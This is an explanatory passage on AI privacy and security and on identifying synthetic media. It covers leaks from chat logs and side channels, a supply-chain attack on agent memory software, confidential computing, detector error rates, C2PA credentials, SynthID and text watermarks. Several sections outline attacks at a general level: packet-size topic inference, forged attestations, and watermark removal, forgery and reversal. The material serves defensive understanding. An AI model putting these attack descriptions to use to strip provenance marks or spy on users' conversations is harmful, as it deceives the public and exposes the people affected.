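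A password may not protect a server if the inference software itself has a weakness. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that several widely used inference programs accepted pickle data over the network from other machines, so an attacker who could reach that connection could run code on the server. The programs treated these messages as safe because they were supposed to come only from other parts of the same system. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another.

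Ordinary flaws like these matter more now that two OpenAI models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, though their cyber safeguards were off and the network had no active defenders.

### What prompts and logs reveal

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a search box. They paste in contracts to summarize, code that contains passwords, medical results they don't understand, and draft letters to a spouse's lawyer. A conversation about divorce may include someone's income, their children's names and what they plan to say in court.

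An agent's log can contain much more than the user typed. If a customer asks the mail assistant when their contract ends, a full record includes the system prompt, the retrieved contract, the tool results and perhaps passages from other customers' files that the search returned by mistake. This copies sensitive documents into a place where their original permissions no longer apply and where engineers may have access to everything. A company can reduce the risk by removing passwords before saving the log, restricting who can read it, and deleting the full text after a few weeks while keeping a shorter record of the actions taken.

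A court can require a company to keep data that users have deleted. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The general obligation lasted until that September, so OpenAI kept many users' deleted conversations beyond its usual deletion period.

Conversations also leak without a break-in when users share a link they think is private, but the company has published the conversation as a public web page. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to make it discoverable, and search engines listed thousands of these pages, some with names and personal problems. OpenAI withdrew the option. Forbes then reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations from xAI's chatbot Grok, whose share button created public pages.

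A tampered add-on can collect prompts as people write them. In September 2026, attackers used a maintainer's account to insert malicious code into MemOS, software that gives agents a memory between sessions. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) reports that the code was available for about three and a half hours. It stole credentials and received the user's current prompt every time an affected agent searched its memory. Encrypting the stored memories would not have protected the prompts, because the malicious code was part of the program that legitimately reads them.

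### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can't get into the server may still learn about a chatbot's answers by watching the connection. Encryption hides the words that travel between the user and the chatbot, but not the size or timing of the packets that carry them. Most chatbots send the answer a few tokens at a time so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. A long word makes a larger packet than a short one, so the sequence of packet sizes depends on the answer.

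In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that guesses the topic of a conversation with a model from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They sent 28 commercial models many differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using only this packet data. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, the classifier for many of the models found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

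The attack doesn't recover the words, and the observer has to choose a topic and train for it in advance. The observer also needs to see the traffic, which an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network might be able to do. The attack hardly matters for a shop's customer-service bot, but a government that could find one in ten conversations about a banned political movement, with no false positives, would be a serious danger to the people asking about it.

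OpenAI and Microsoft added random amounts of filler to their packets after the researchers reported the problem, and some other providers introduced similar protections. Sending several tokens at once also obscures the pattern but makes the text appear less smoothly. The researchers found that these measures weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. Sending the complete answer in one packet of fixed size would hide nearly everything but make users wait.

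### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect a prompt while it travels and while it is stored, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it to run the model. During that time, an administrator at the cloud company, or an intruder with the same access, may be able to copy it from memory. Confidential computing protects data during processing. The processor reserves a closed-off area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, can start or stop the program inside but can't read its data. NVIDIA has offered this on its AI processors since the H100.

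The customer also needs proof that the closed-off area exists and contains the right program. To provide it, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer, a process called attestation. The customer's device sends the prompt only after verifying the signature and checking that the hash matches a version it accepts. It encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. Attestation is useful only if someone has examined the accepted version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service uses a similar approach with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

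Confidential computing would hide a contract handled by the mail assistant from the cloud host's staff and from other customers on the same machine. It wouldn't stop the approved program from writing the contract to an open log, as DeepSeek's systems did with chats. It also wouldn't stop the model from following an instruction in a stranger's email, change the sizes of the packets leaving the server, or prevent a poisoned model from running.

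The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, university researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used the recordings to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, and could then forge the attestations that customers rely on, including for systems with NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their processors aren't designed to resist this kind of physical attack. A company that uses confidential computing because it distrusts a cloud host's software therefore still gets most of the protection it pays for. If it distrusts the people with physical access to the servers, it should keep its most sensitive documents on its own machines.

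## What it means to identify synthetic content

The wholesaler's bookkeeper released a payment because of a voice message that sounded like the finance director. The question "Is this message fake?" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

The bookkeeper might want to know whether a machine made the recording. A detector program estimates this from the content alone. A narrower question is whether one particular model made it. The model's provider can answer that if its software adds a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching tool can find later. The bookkeeper might also want to check whether the file has changed since someone signed it. Content Credentials are designed for this. They are signed metadata, in the C2PA standard, that record a file's origin and edits. Finally, the bookkeeper might need to know whether the finance director is really the one asking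 for the payment. That takes an identity check, such as calling the director back on a number already on file.

Whether a recording is synthetic doesn't settle whether the request in it is genuine. A director with a sore throat might type a request and have a voice clone read it out, so the recording is synthetic but the request is genuine. A thief might instead play back a real recording of the director approving an earlier payment. A perfect detector would not flag it, even though the director didn't make the new request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that even correctly detecting a cloned voice prevents nothing if the warning comes after the payment or the recipient ignores it.

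| Question | Method | Positive result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a machine make this? | Detector | The content resembles known synthetic content | It may be genuine, or come from a generator the detector handles badly |
| Did this particular model make it? | Watermark | A system that uses this watermark probably made or edited it | Another model may have made it, or someone removed the mark |
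| Has the file changed since someone signed it? | Content Credentials | The file and its record match what the signer signed | The file never had credentials, or lost them in an upload or screenshot |
| Is this person making the request? | Identity check | The person confirms the request | The request remains unconfirmed |

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that searches an uploaded image or audio file for Content Credentials and a watermark. It can confirm that OpenAI's tools made the file. If it finds neither signal, it gives no definite conclusion, because people can strip both.

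None of the four methods can establish that content is true. The signature on a valid credential, like the one on a signed model file, can't show that the signer was honest. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

### Hard cases

Many items are partly synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests calling an item synthetic only when a generative step materially changes the property in question. Under this definition, the same item can be synthetic for one purpose and not for another.

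Their review covers images and video, but the test also works for text. If a student has a model correct the grammar in a history essay, the corrections hardly matter when the teacher is grading the argument, but they would matter in a foreign-language exam, where the grammar itself is being graded. Some detectors allow for answers between "AI" and "Human". Pangram, a commercial text detector, also has a "Mixed" label and adds a score for the amount of AI assistance. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) counts "Mixed" text as AI content. This is reasonable for comparing how much campaigns use AI. The study doesn't aim to judge individual documents, though, and a school that allows proofreading could not use the same rule.

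A photograph that a phone has sharpened with AI raises a similar problem. The sharpening probably doesn't matter to an insurer checking a car door for a dent. But if the insurer needs to read the license plate and the software has replaced a blurred digit with a likely one, the part the insurer needs is synthetic. A credential could record the sharpening if the phone signs its pictures, as some now do. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited. They expect most media to mix captured and generated material, so it will often be a mistake to ask whether a whole item is real or fake.

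Suppose a hospital director approves a true announcement and lets a clone of their voice read it in five languages. A detector could correctly flag the recording as synthetic, but that wouldn't make the announcement false. The important question is whether the director consented, which neither a detector nor a watermark can show. A record of the consent could show it, and the hospital could also sign the file. Even an honest recording may need a label. The EU's AI Act requires clear labelling in key cases, including deepfakes, from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

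A genuine video of a flood can pass every technical check even if its caption gives the wrong city and year, because the video is not synthetic and any credential it has may be valid. A signed recording date would show that the caption is false. Without one, searching for earlier copies of the video is more useful than analyzing its pixels.

### Provider logs

A provider can also keep a record of what its model produces. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches the record for a close match. Unlike watermarking, this method requires no change to the output. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*.

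The provider can store a fingerprint instead of the full output. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, and the useful kind stays the same or nearly the same after small edits. Two different images can occasionally produce the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. The provider must then also store something for the reviewer to look at, such as a thumbnail, which adds to storage costs. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful to investigators but not dependable enough for verdicts shown to the public.

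China requires providers of what it calls deep synthesis services to store logs. In the EU, fingerprinting and logging are optional under the voluntary code on labelling AI content, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal search tools that could use a video's images or sound to trace it to Sora, the company's video generator. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026. A log is useful only while someone keeps it and answers queries about it, and a model running on a private computer does not necessarily create one.

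A match in the log does not always mean that the model composed the text. If a user pastes in a newspaper paragraph and asks the model to fix a comma, the log will contain nearly the whole paragraph as the model's output. The log may also identify the account that made the request, but as Jia and colleagues note, people share and steal accounts, and the person who publishes an item may not be the one who generated it.

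Storing conversations to detect AI text also raises a privacy problem. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, so someone could use that right to erase the evidence that a text was AI-generated. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override such requests temporarily. That is a lot to ask, since the provider would be keeping everyone's conversations to catch a few people who misuse the system.

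### Error rates and base rates

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it as synthetic if the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic items but also wrongly flags more genuine ones.

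A detector's overall accuracy depends on the proportion of fake and genuine items in the test. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the images were fake, so a detector that called everything fake would have been 79% accurate. Three of the detectors came close to doing that and recognized almost none of the genuine images.

The base rate, which is the share of synthetic items among all the items checked, matters just as much once a detector is deployed. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are fake, using a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The detector catches 950 of the fakes but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine items. The table compares this with a setting where half the items are fake, such as a queue of files that users have already reported.

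| | 1,000 fakes in 1,000,000 items | 500,000 fakes in 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 950 | 475,000 |
| Genuine items flagged | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| Total flagged | 10,940 | 480,000 |
| Share of flagged items that are fake | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| Fakes missed | 50 | 25,000 |
| Share of unflagged items that are fake | 0.005% | 4.8% |

In both settings, the detector is 95 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine item, but the platform has 999 genuine items for every fake, so most of the flags there are wrong. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flagged items that are fake is *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

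On the platform, catching every fake would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%. Adding detectors can lower this share if it increases false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with a combination of several. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% for the combination, whose false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

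Ho and colleagues suggest checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. The harm done by a false alarm also matters. A callback that delays a large payment by five minutes may be worth making even if there are eleven false alarms for every real attack. False alarms are harder to justify when they lead to accusations of cheating. At an FPR of 1%, a detector would flag about 100 of 10,000 honest essays, and a teacher could not tell from the score that an essay was one of them. Jia and colleagues accept a detector's score as a reason to look more closely but consider it far too weak for a public accusation.

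### What AUROC can hide

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic item above a random genuine one, so 50% is random guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for researchers because it doesn't change with the base rate, but for the same reason it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong.

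AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 95%. Detector A scores 5% of genuine photos, perhaps heavily sharpened ones, higher than any fake and ranks everything else correctly. At an FPR of 1%, it catches no fakes. Detector B scores 5% of fakes lower than any genuine photo and ranks everything else correctly, so it can catch 95% of fakes with no false alarms. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes the TPR at an FPR of 1% for this reason, since it would distinguish the two detectors.

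A detector may also rank items well but come with a badly chosen threshold. In *VendorBench-100*, the detector DRCT was better than any other open-source detector at ranking fakes above genuine images, but it missed many fakes at its default threshold. Its users could pick a better threshold if they had enough genuine and synthetic items of their own to test it on.

Averaging the AUROC over several datasets can also overstate how well a detector works on a mixture of them. For example, a detector might score genuine studio portraits between 10 and 20 and fake ones between 30 and 40, but score genuine compressed social media images between 60 and 70 and fake ones between 80 and 90. Its AUROC is 100% on each set but only 75% on an equal mixture of the two, because the genuine social media images score higher than the fake portraits, so no single threshold works for both sets. In *When AUC Misleads*,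 Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) tested deepfake detectors on seven datasets and found that the average AUROC consistently overestimated their performance on combined data.

### How well could any detector do?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on how well any detector can identify machine-written text. The limit depends on the total variation distance, *D*, between the model's writing and people's. For any set of possible texts, there is a probability that the model writes a text in the set and a probability that a person does. *D* is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the model and people write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

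A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its TPR is the probability that a text from the model falls in the flagged set, and its FPR is the probability that a person's text does. The two rates differ by at most *D*, so TPR ≤ FPR + *D*. Applying this bound at every threshold gives AUROC ≤ ½ + *D* − *D*²/2.

If *D* is 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 59.5%, and a detector with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 11% of machine-written texts. If *D* is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 68%. The detector in the platform example, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, would be possible for text only if *D* were at least 0.94.

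The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large *D* is. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if *D* shrinks as models improve. It may not, because a model can get better at arithmetic or programming without writing more like a person. The limit also applies to a decision about a single sample.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If *D* is above zero, the distance between a collection of machine texts and a collection of human texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, which raises the limit on the AUROC.

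Suppose a model uses a certain turn of phrase in 55% of its posts, people use it in 45% of theirs, and their posts differ in no other way. *D* is then 0.1, and a single post is very weak evidence. In 100 posts, though, the model will use the phrase about 55 times and a person about 45 times, so counting its uses gives an AUROC of about 92%. At an FPR of 1%, counting would catch only about a third of the machine accounts with 100 posts from each, but about 95% with 400. By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/*D*², so halving *D* quadruples the number needed.

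A longer text can help in the same way. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised the AUROC from 73% to 97%. Rewording machine-written text reduced detection performance by about 15%, though longer texts were still easier to detect. The experiments used models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, so they support the claim that longer texts are easier to detect, but they don't show how large the effect is for current models.

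The simplest version of the reply assumes that the samples are independent, but sentences in one essay share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to related samples. Each of these adds less new evidence, so the detector needs more of them. The best possible detector would also need to know how often people and the model write each text, which a real detector can only estimate.

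All the samples must also come from the same kind of source. That may be true of a fully automated account, but if a person writes some posts and generates others, the posts fit neither of the two possibilities the proof compares. A teacher with one short essay can't simply add the student's earlier essays to the sample, because a student who wrote all of those unaided may still have used a model for this one.

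## Watermarks and signed credentials for images, audio and video

A camera or AI product can record a file's origin when creating it, so that a detector doesn't have to infer it from the content. Content Credentials store this record as signed metadata alongside the picture or sound, while a watermark hides a very short record in the pixels or sound itself. Several large companies now use both, because metadata holds more detail but is easy to lose, and a watermark survives more handling.

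### How a credential is made and checked

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by the BBC and Microsoft. Leica released the first consumer camera that supported the standard in October 2023.

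Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door for an insurance claim, using a phone that supports Content Credentials. The phone writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the phone's model and the time. In a similar example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the assertions also include a thumbnail and hashes of the photograph. The hashes bind the assertions to that picture.

The phone then lists the assertions in a document called a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Together, the assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the phone embeds in the image file.

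The insurer also needs to know whose key made the signature. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to, say, the phone's manufacturer. A higher authority signs that authority's own certificate, and the chain ends at an authority that the insurer's software already lists as trusted. Browsers verify websites in much the same way. A timestamp service can also sign the time, so that software can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

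To validate the photograph, the insurer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, lists four possible results. The result is "valid" if the manifest's hashes and signature are correct, and "trusted" if the certificates also lead to an authority on the list. It is "invalid" if something doesn't match, and "not present" if the file has no manifest.

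### One photograph, from camera to screenshot

Before sending the photograph, the driver crops it in an editing program and exports the result. C2PA recommends making a new manifest at significant points like this one. A program that supports the standard adds a second manifest, which records the crop, refers to the first manifest and contains a hash of the new version. The insurer can then see records of both the capture and the edit.

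A program that doesn't support the standard may discard the manifest. It may instead copy the old manifest into the new file, where the hash no longer matches the picture. The insurer's software would then report the credential as invalid, just as it would if someone had painted in the dent.

The driver sends the photograph through a messaging app. Most platforms recompress uploaded pictures and drop their metadata, so the Content Credentials are usually lost at this step. If they survive, they are lost when a claims handler takes a screenshot for the case notes, because the screenshot is a new file that contains only what was on the screen. The insurer's software can't distinguish the screenshot from a picture taken with a camera that never supported Content Credentials. The insurer could have avoided the problem by asking the driver to upload the original file to its own website.

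Young and colleagues recommend that the company that makes a manifest keep a copy online and hide an identifying number in the picture as a watermark. If the metadata disappears, software reads the number and retrieves the copy. They also suggest that verification sites consider showing the public only results from manifests that are intact or recovered this way, and leaving weaker signals to investigators.

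### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a photograph of a dent doesn't show that the dent is real, because a camera will produce an equally valid signature for a photograph of a printed fake.

The insurer would also like to know when and where the driver took the picture, but the standard protects these details less well than it seems to. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of the C2PA specifications and the software that implements them. They found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking program displayed the false location. The signature doesn't cover the location, so that people can remove it later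 for privacy.

A stolen or misused key can cause trouble long after its owner finds out. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking program still reported the signature as valid, while another approved program reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, again for privacy.

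Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than the image remained valid.

Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in the rules and software around the cryptography, not in the cryptography itself, so C2PA can fix them. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification but addressed none of the remaining concerns in version 2.4, from April 2026. The team advises against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until those concerns are resolved. An insurer could still use a valid credential to speed up a small claim, but the timestamp alone would be a poor reason to pay a large one.

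Cameras are also vulnerable because the person who might want to cheat holds the device. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can give high-confidence results only if its maker protects the signing key in secure hardware. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how well a device protects its key, but checking programs still need a clear way to show users this information.

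### How SynthID marks pictures and sound

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermarking system. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder scores how likely an image is to contain the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image generator, including other companies'.

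Developers train the networks together. The encoder *f* turns an image *x* into a marked copy, *f*(*x*). Software then applies a random everyday change *τ*, such as cropping or compression, to both the marked and unmarked versions, and the decoder *g* has to tell which is which. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimize the average of

ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

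The function ℓ penalizes wrong answers. The first term penalizes missing a mark, and the second penalizes finding one that isn't there. The distance *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference the developers allow. A larger *ε* makes the mark more durable but easier to see. Black-and-white photographs, logos and nearly uniform images leave little room to hide a mark, and Google can choose not to mark the hardest cases.

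The watermark can also contain a payload, a string of bits that might identify the company or model. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. When Google applied everyday changes at their harshest settings, the decoder read 98.07% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly about 7% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged images. Even so, a system that uses the payload to retrieve a lost manifest would need redundancy to correct errors.

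SynthID hides its audio watermark in the frequencies that make up the sound, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google's checking tool shows which segments of an audio or video file contain a watermark, so it could find one generated passage in an otherwise genuine recording if that passage came from a product that uses SynthID.

### How well the watermark survives

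Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarking systems on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, such as rotation, added noise and compression. They set the thresholds so that each system wrongly found a mark in about 0.1% of unmarked images. The table shows the share of marked images that each system detected.

| Changes applied | SynthID-O | Best other system |
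|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, harshest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation, harshest setting | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Noise, harshest setting | 99.96% | 100.00% |

These results are strong, particularly for combined changes, which are common when people crop a picture, add text and post it. But Google ran the test itself, used only still images, and did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The figures are also for the partner version, and Google has not published error rates for its public checking tool.

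A false-positive rate of 0.1% still matters when marked images are rare. If 1% of the images people checked were marked, about 91% of positive results would be correct, based on SynthID-O's figures at the harshest settings. Google's FAQ describes false positives as very rare, and the public tool may use a stricter threshold.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's check found a SynthID watermark in only 36 (18%) of 200 pictures that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. This is weak evidence about the watermark's durability, because OpenAI was still introducing it and most of the pictures probably never had one. It does show that many unmarked images can circulate even when a company has adopted a good watermark. The check found no marks in 200 real photographs, but that sample was too small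 to reveal a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker might remove a watermark to pass off a synthetic picture as genuine, or add one to make a genuine picture appear synthetic. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks from images and audio almost every time, with little loss of quality, and they expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best current systems. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are easier still to remove or fake.

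Jia and colleagues describe an audit of watermarks for one family of image generators, in which a single marked picture could be enough to remove or forge the mark. Google tries to stop people copying its marks by training its encoder to make each mark depend on the picture it is in. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the marks in pictures that people have already published.

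Attackers can also use public checking tools to test whether an attack has worked. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a tool public. Google sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks, and OpenAI limits how often developers can use its service.

An attacker can deceive people without breaking a watermark or credential. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a protest could make a trivial change to it with an AI editor, which correctly marks the result, and then circulate the marked copy as proof that the protest was staged. Young and colleagues call attempts to make genuine content look synthetic, or the opposite, "reversal" attacks. A credential and a watermark in the same file can also contradict each other, as the title of *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized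 Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) suggests, so a website has to decide which to show.

### Checking tools in 2026

OpenAI has added Content Credentials to generated images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that it was also adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its developer service. It released a preview of its public verification tool the same day. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July, and in October it began expanding this work to text in the EU. The tool now accepts images, audio files and PDFs.

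OpenAI's service for developers reports the credential and the watermark separately and gives no overall verdict. For a screenshot of a ChatGPT image, it might therefore report a watermark but no credential. The service counts a credential as detected only if OpenAI issued it and it records that AI generated the content. It would return "not_detected" for a news photograph with a valid credential from a camera maker.

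OpenAI tells developers to treat that result as "an absence of detected evidence", not as proof that a person made the content. Even if nobody has stripped signals from the file, it may come from an older OpenAI model that didn't add them or from another company's AI.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, having tested it with journalists and researchers since 2025 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector checks images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). Before the public release, most people had to use Gemini or OpenAI's website (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Gemini can also check Content Credentials, according to the EBU, the association of European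 public broadcasters.

The detector reports either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". According to Rijo, Google's FAQ says a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, and the website says the tool "is not a general AI detector". By May 2026, Google had counted more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID marks. It now reports a million verification requests a day.

### Marking rules in the EU, California and China

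Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide generative AI systems and those that use them, called deployers. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form that makes them detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes, though a lighter form of disclosure is enough for artistic and satirical works. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

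These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to comply. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and adds no duties to the Act, but gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with it. It asks providers for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, with an exception for free-form text. Plain text, unlike a PDF, has no file structure to hold metadata. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed, including 103 that signed the section for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta,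 Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI. Providers that haven't signed must still comply with the Act.

California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages. Young and colleagues summarized it in January 2026, when legislators were still amending it. From August 2026, providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and supply a free checking tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data and show it to users, and sites that host AI models may not knowingly offer generators that omit the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data.

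China's deep synthesis rules require providers to mark AI-generated content and to label it conspicuously if it might mislead the public. They forbid anyone from removing or hiding the labels. Measures in force since September 2025 also require a hidden label in the file's metadata.

Young and colleagues warn that some of these laws require more than the technology can deliver. California requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, but a beginner can remove a visible logo. They also worry that platforms will meet the duty to show provenance data by displaying unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

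### Do marks make unmarked fakes more believable?

The main objection to marking is that it identifies only content from companies and people who comply. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026), an opinion piece in Time, argues that these tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. The AI image that a Nikon camera signed shows how this could happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) similarly warns that watermarking laws could increase trust in deepfakes that lack the required mark, since much of the technology is open source. Someone who runs a downloaded image generator can leave out the step that adds the watermark.

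A missing mark can make an image less likely to be synthetic without making it less likely to be a deceptive fake. Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains 900 genuine photographs, 90 harmless AI pictures and 10 AI fakes meant to deceive. A checking tool finds marks in 80 of the harmless AI pictures but in none of the fakes, whose makers avoided products that add marks. Among the 920 unmarked images, the share made by AI is 2.2%, down from 10% in the full set, but the share meant to deceive is slightly higher, at 1.1% instead of 1%.

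The result depends on whether any of the people making fakes use products that mark their output. If the tool also caught one of the ten fakes, the share of deceptive images among the unmarked ones would fall just below its original 1%. If it caught five, the share would be about 0.5%. Some people who make fakes will use whatever product is convenient without thinking about watermarks, so even incomplete marking probably catches more deception than it hides. It does much less against a careful fraudster, who can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

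The more serious part of the objection is that people may take a missing mark as a sign that content is authentic. Google and OpenAI both explain that a negative result proves nothing, but someone who sees "Watermark not detected" under a shocking video may not read the explanation. A platform can reduce this risk by labelling marked content and showing no result for the rest.

Young and colleagues want more effort to go into certifying genuine media. A newspaper that signs its photographs lets readers check them directly, rather than draw conclusions from a missing AI mark. But people may then start to distrust genuine pictures that have no credential. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that most images on the internet will have neither a watermark nor a credential. If a bystander with an old phone takes the only photograph of an event, neither system can help show that it is real.

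## Watermarks in generated text

The text watermarks now in use put the signal in the choice of words. They make the random draw that picks each token depend on a secret key, so that someone with the key can later check whether the words follow the pattern. The mark survives copying and pasting because it consists of the words themselves. Software can mark a photograph by changing every pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, but any change to a word is visible. A developer could hide invisible characters between the words, but retyping the text removes them.

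### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the simplest of the main designs in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, the software combines the previous token with the secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a set amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token before converting the scores into probabilities. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "begin" and "start" each had a 50% probability and only "begin" were green, its probability would rise to 88%.

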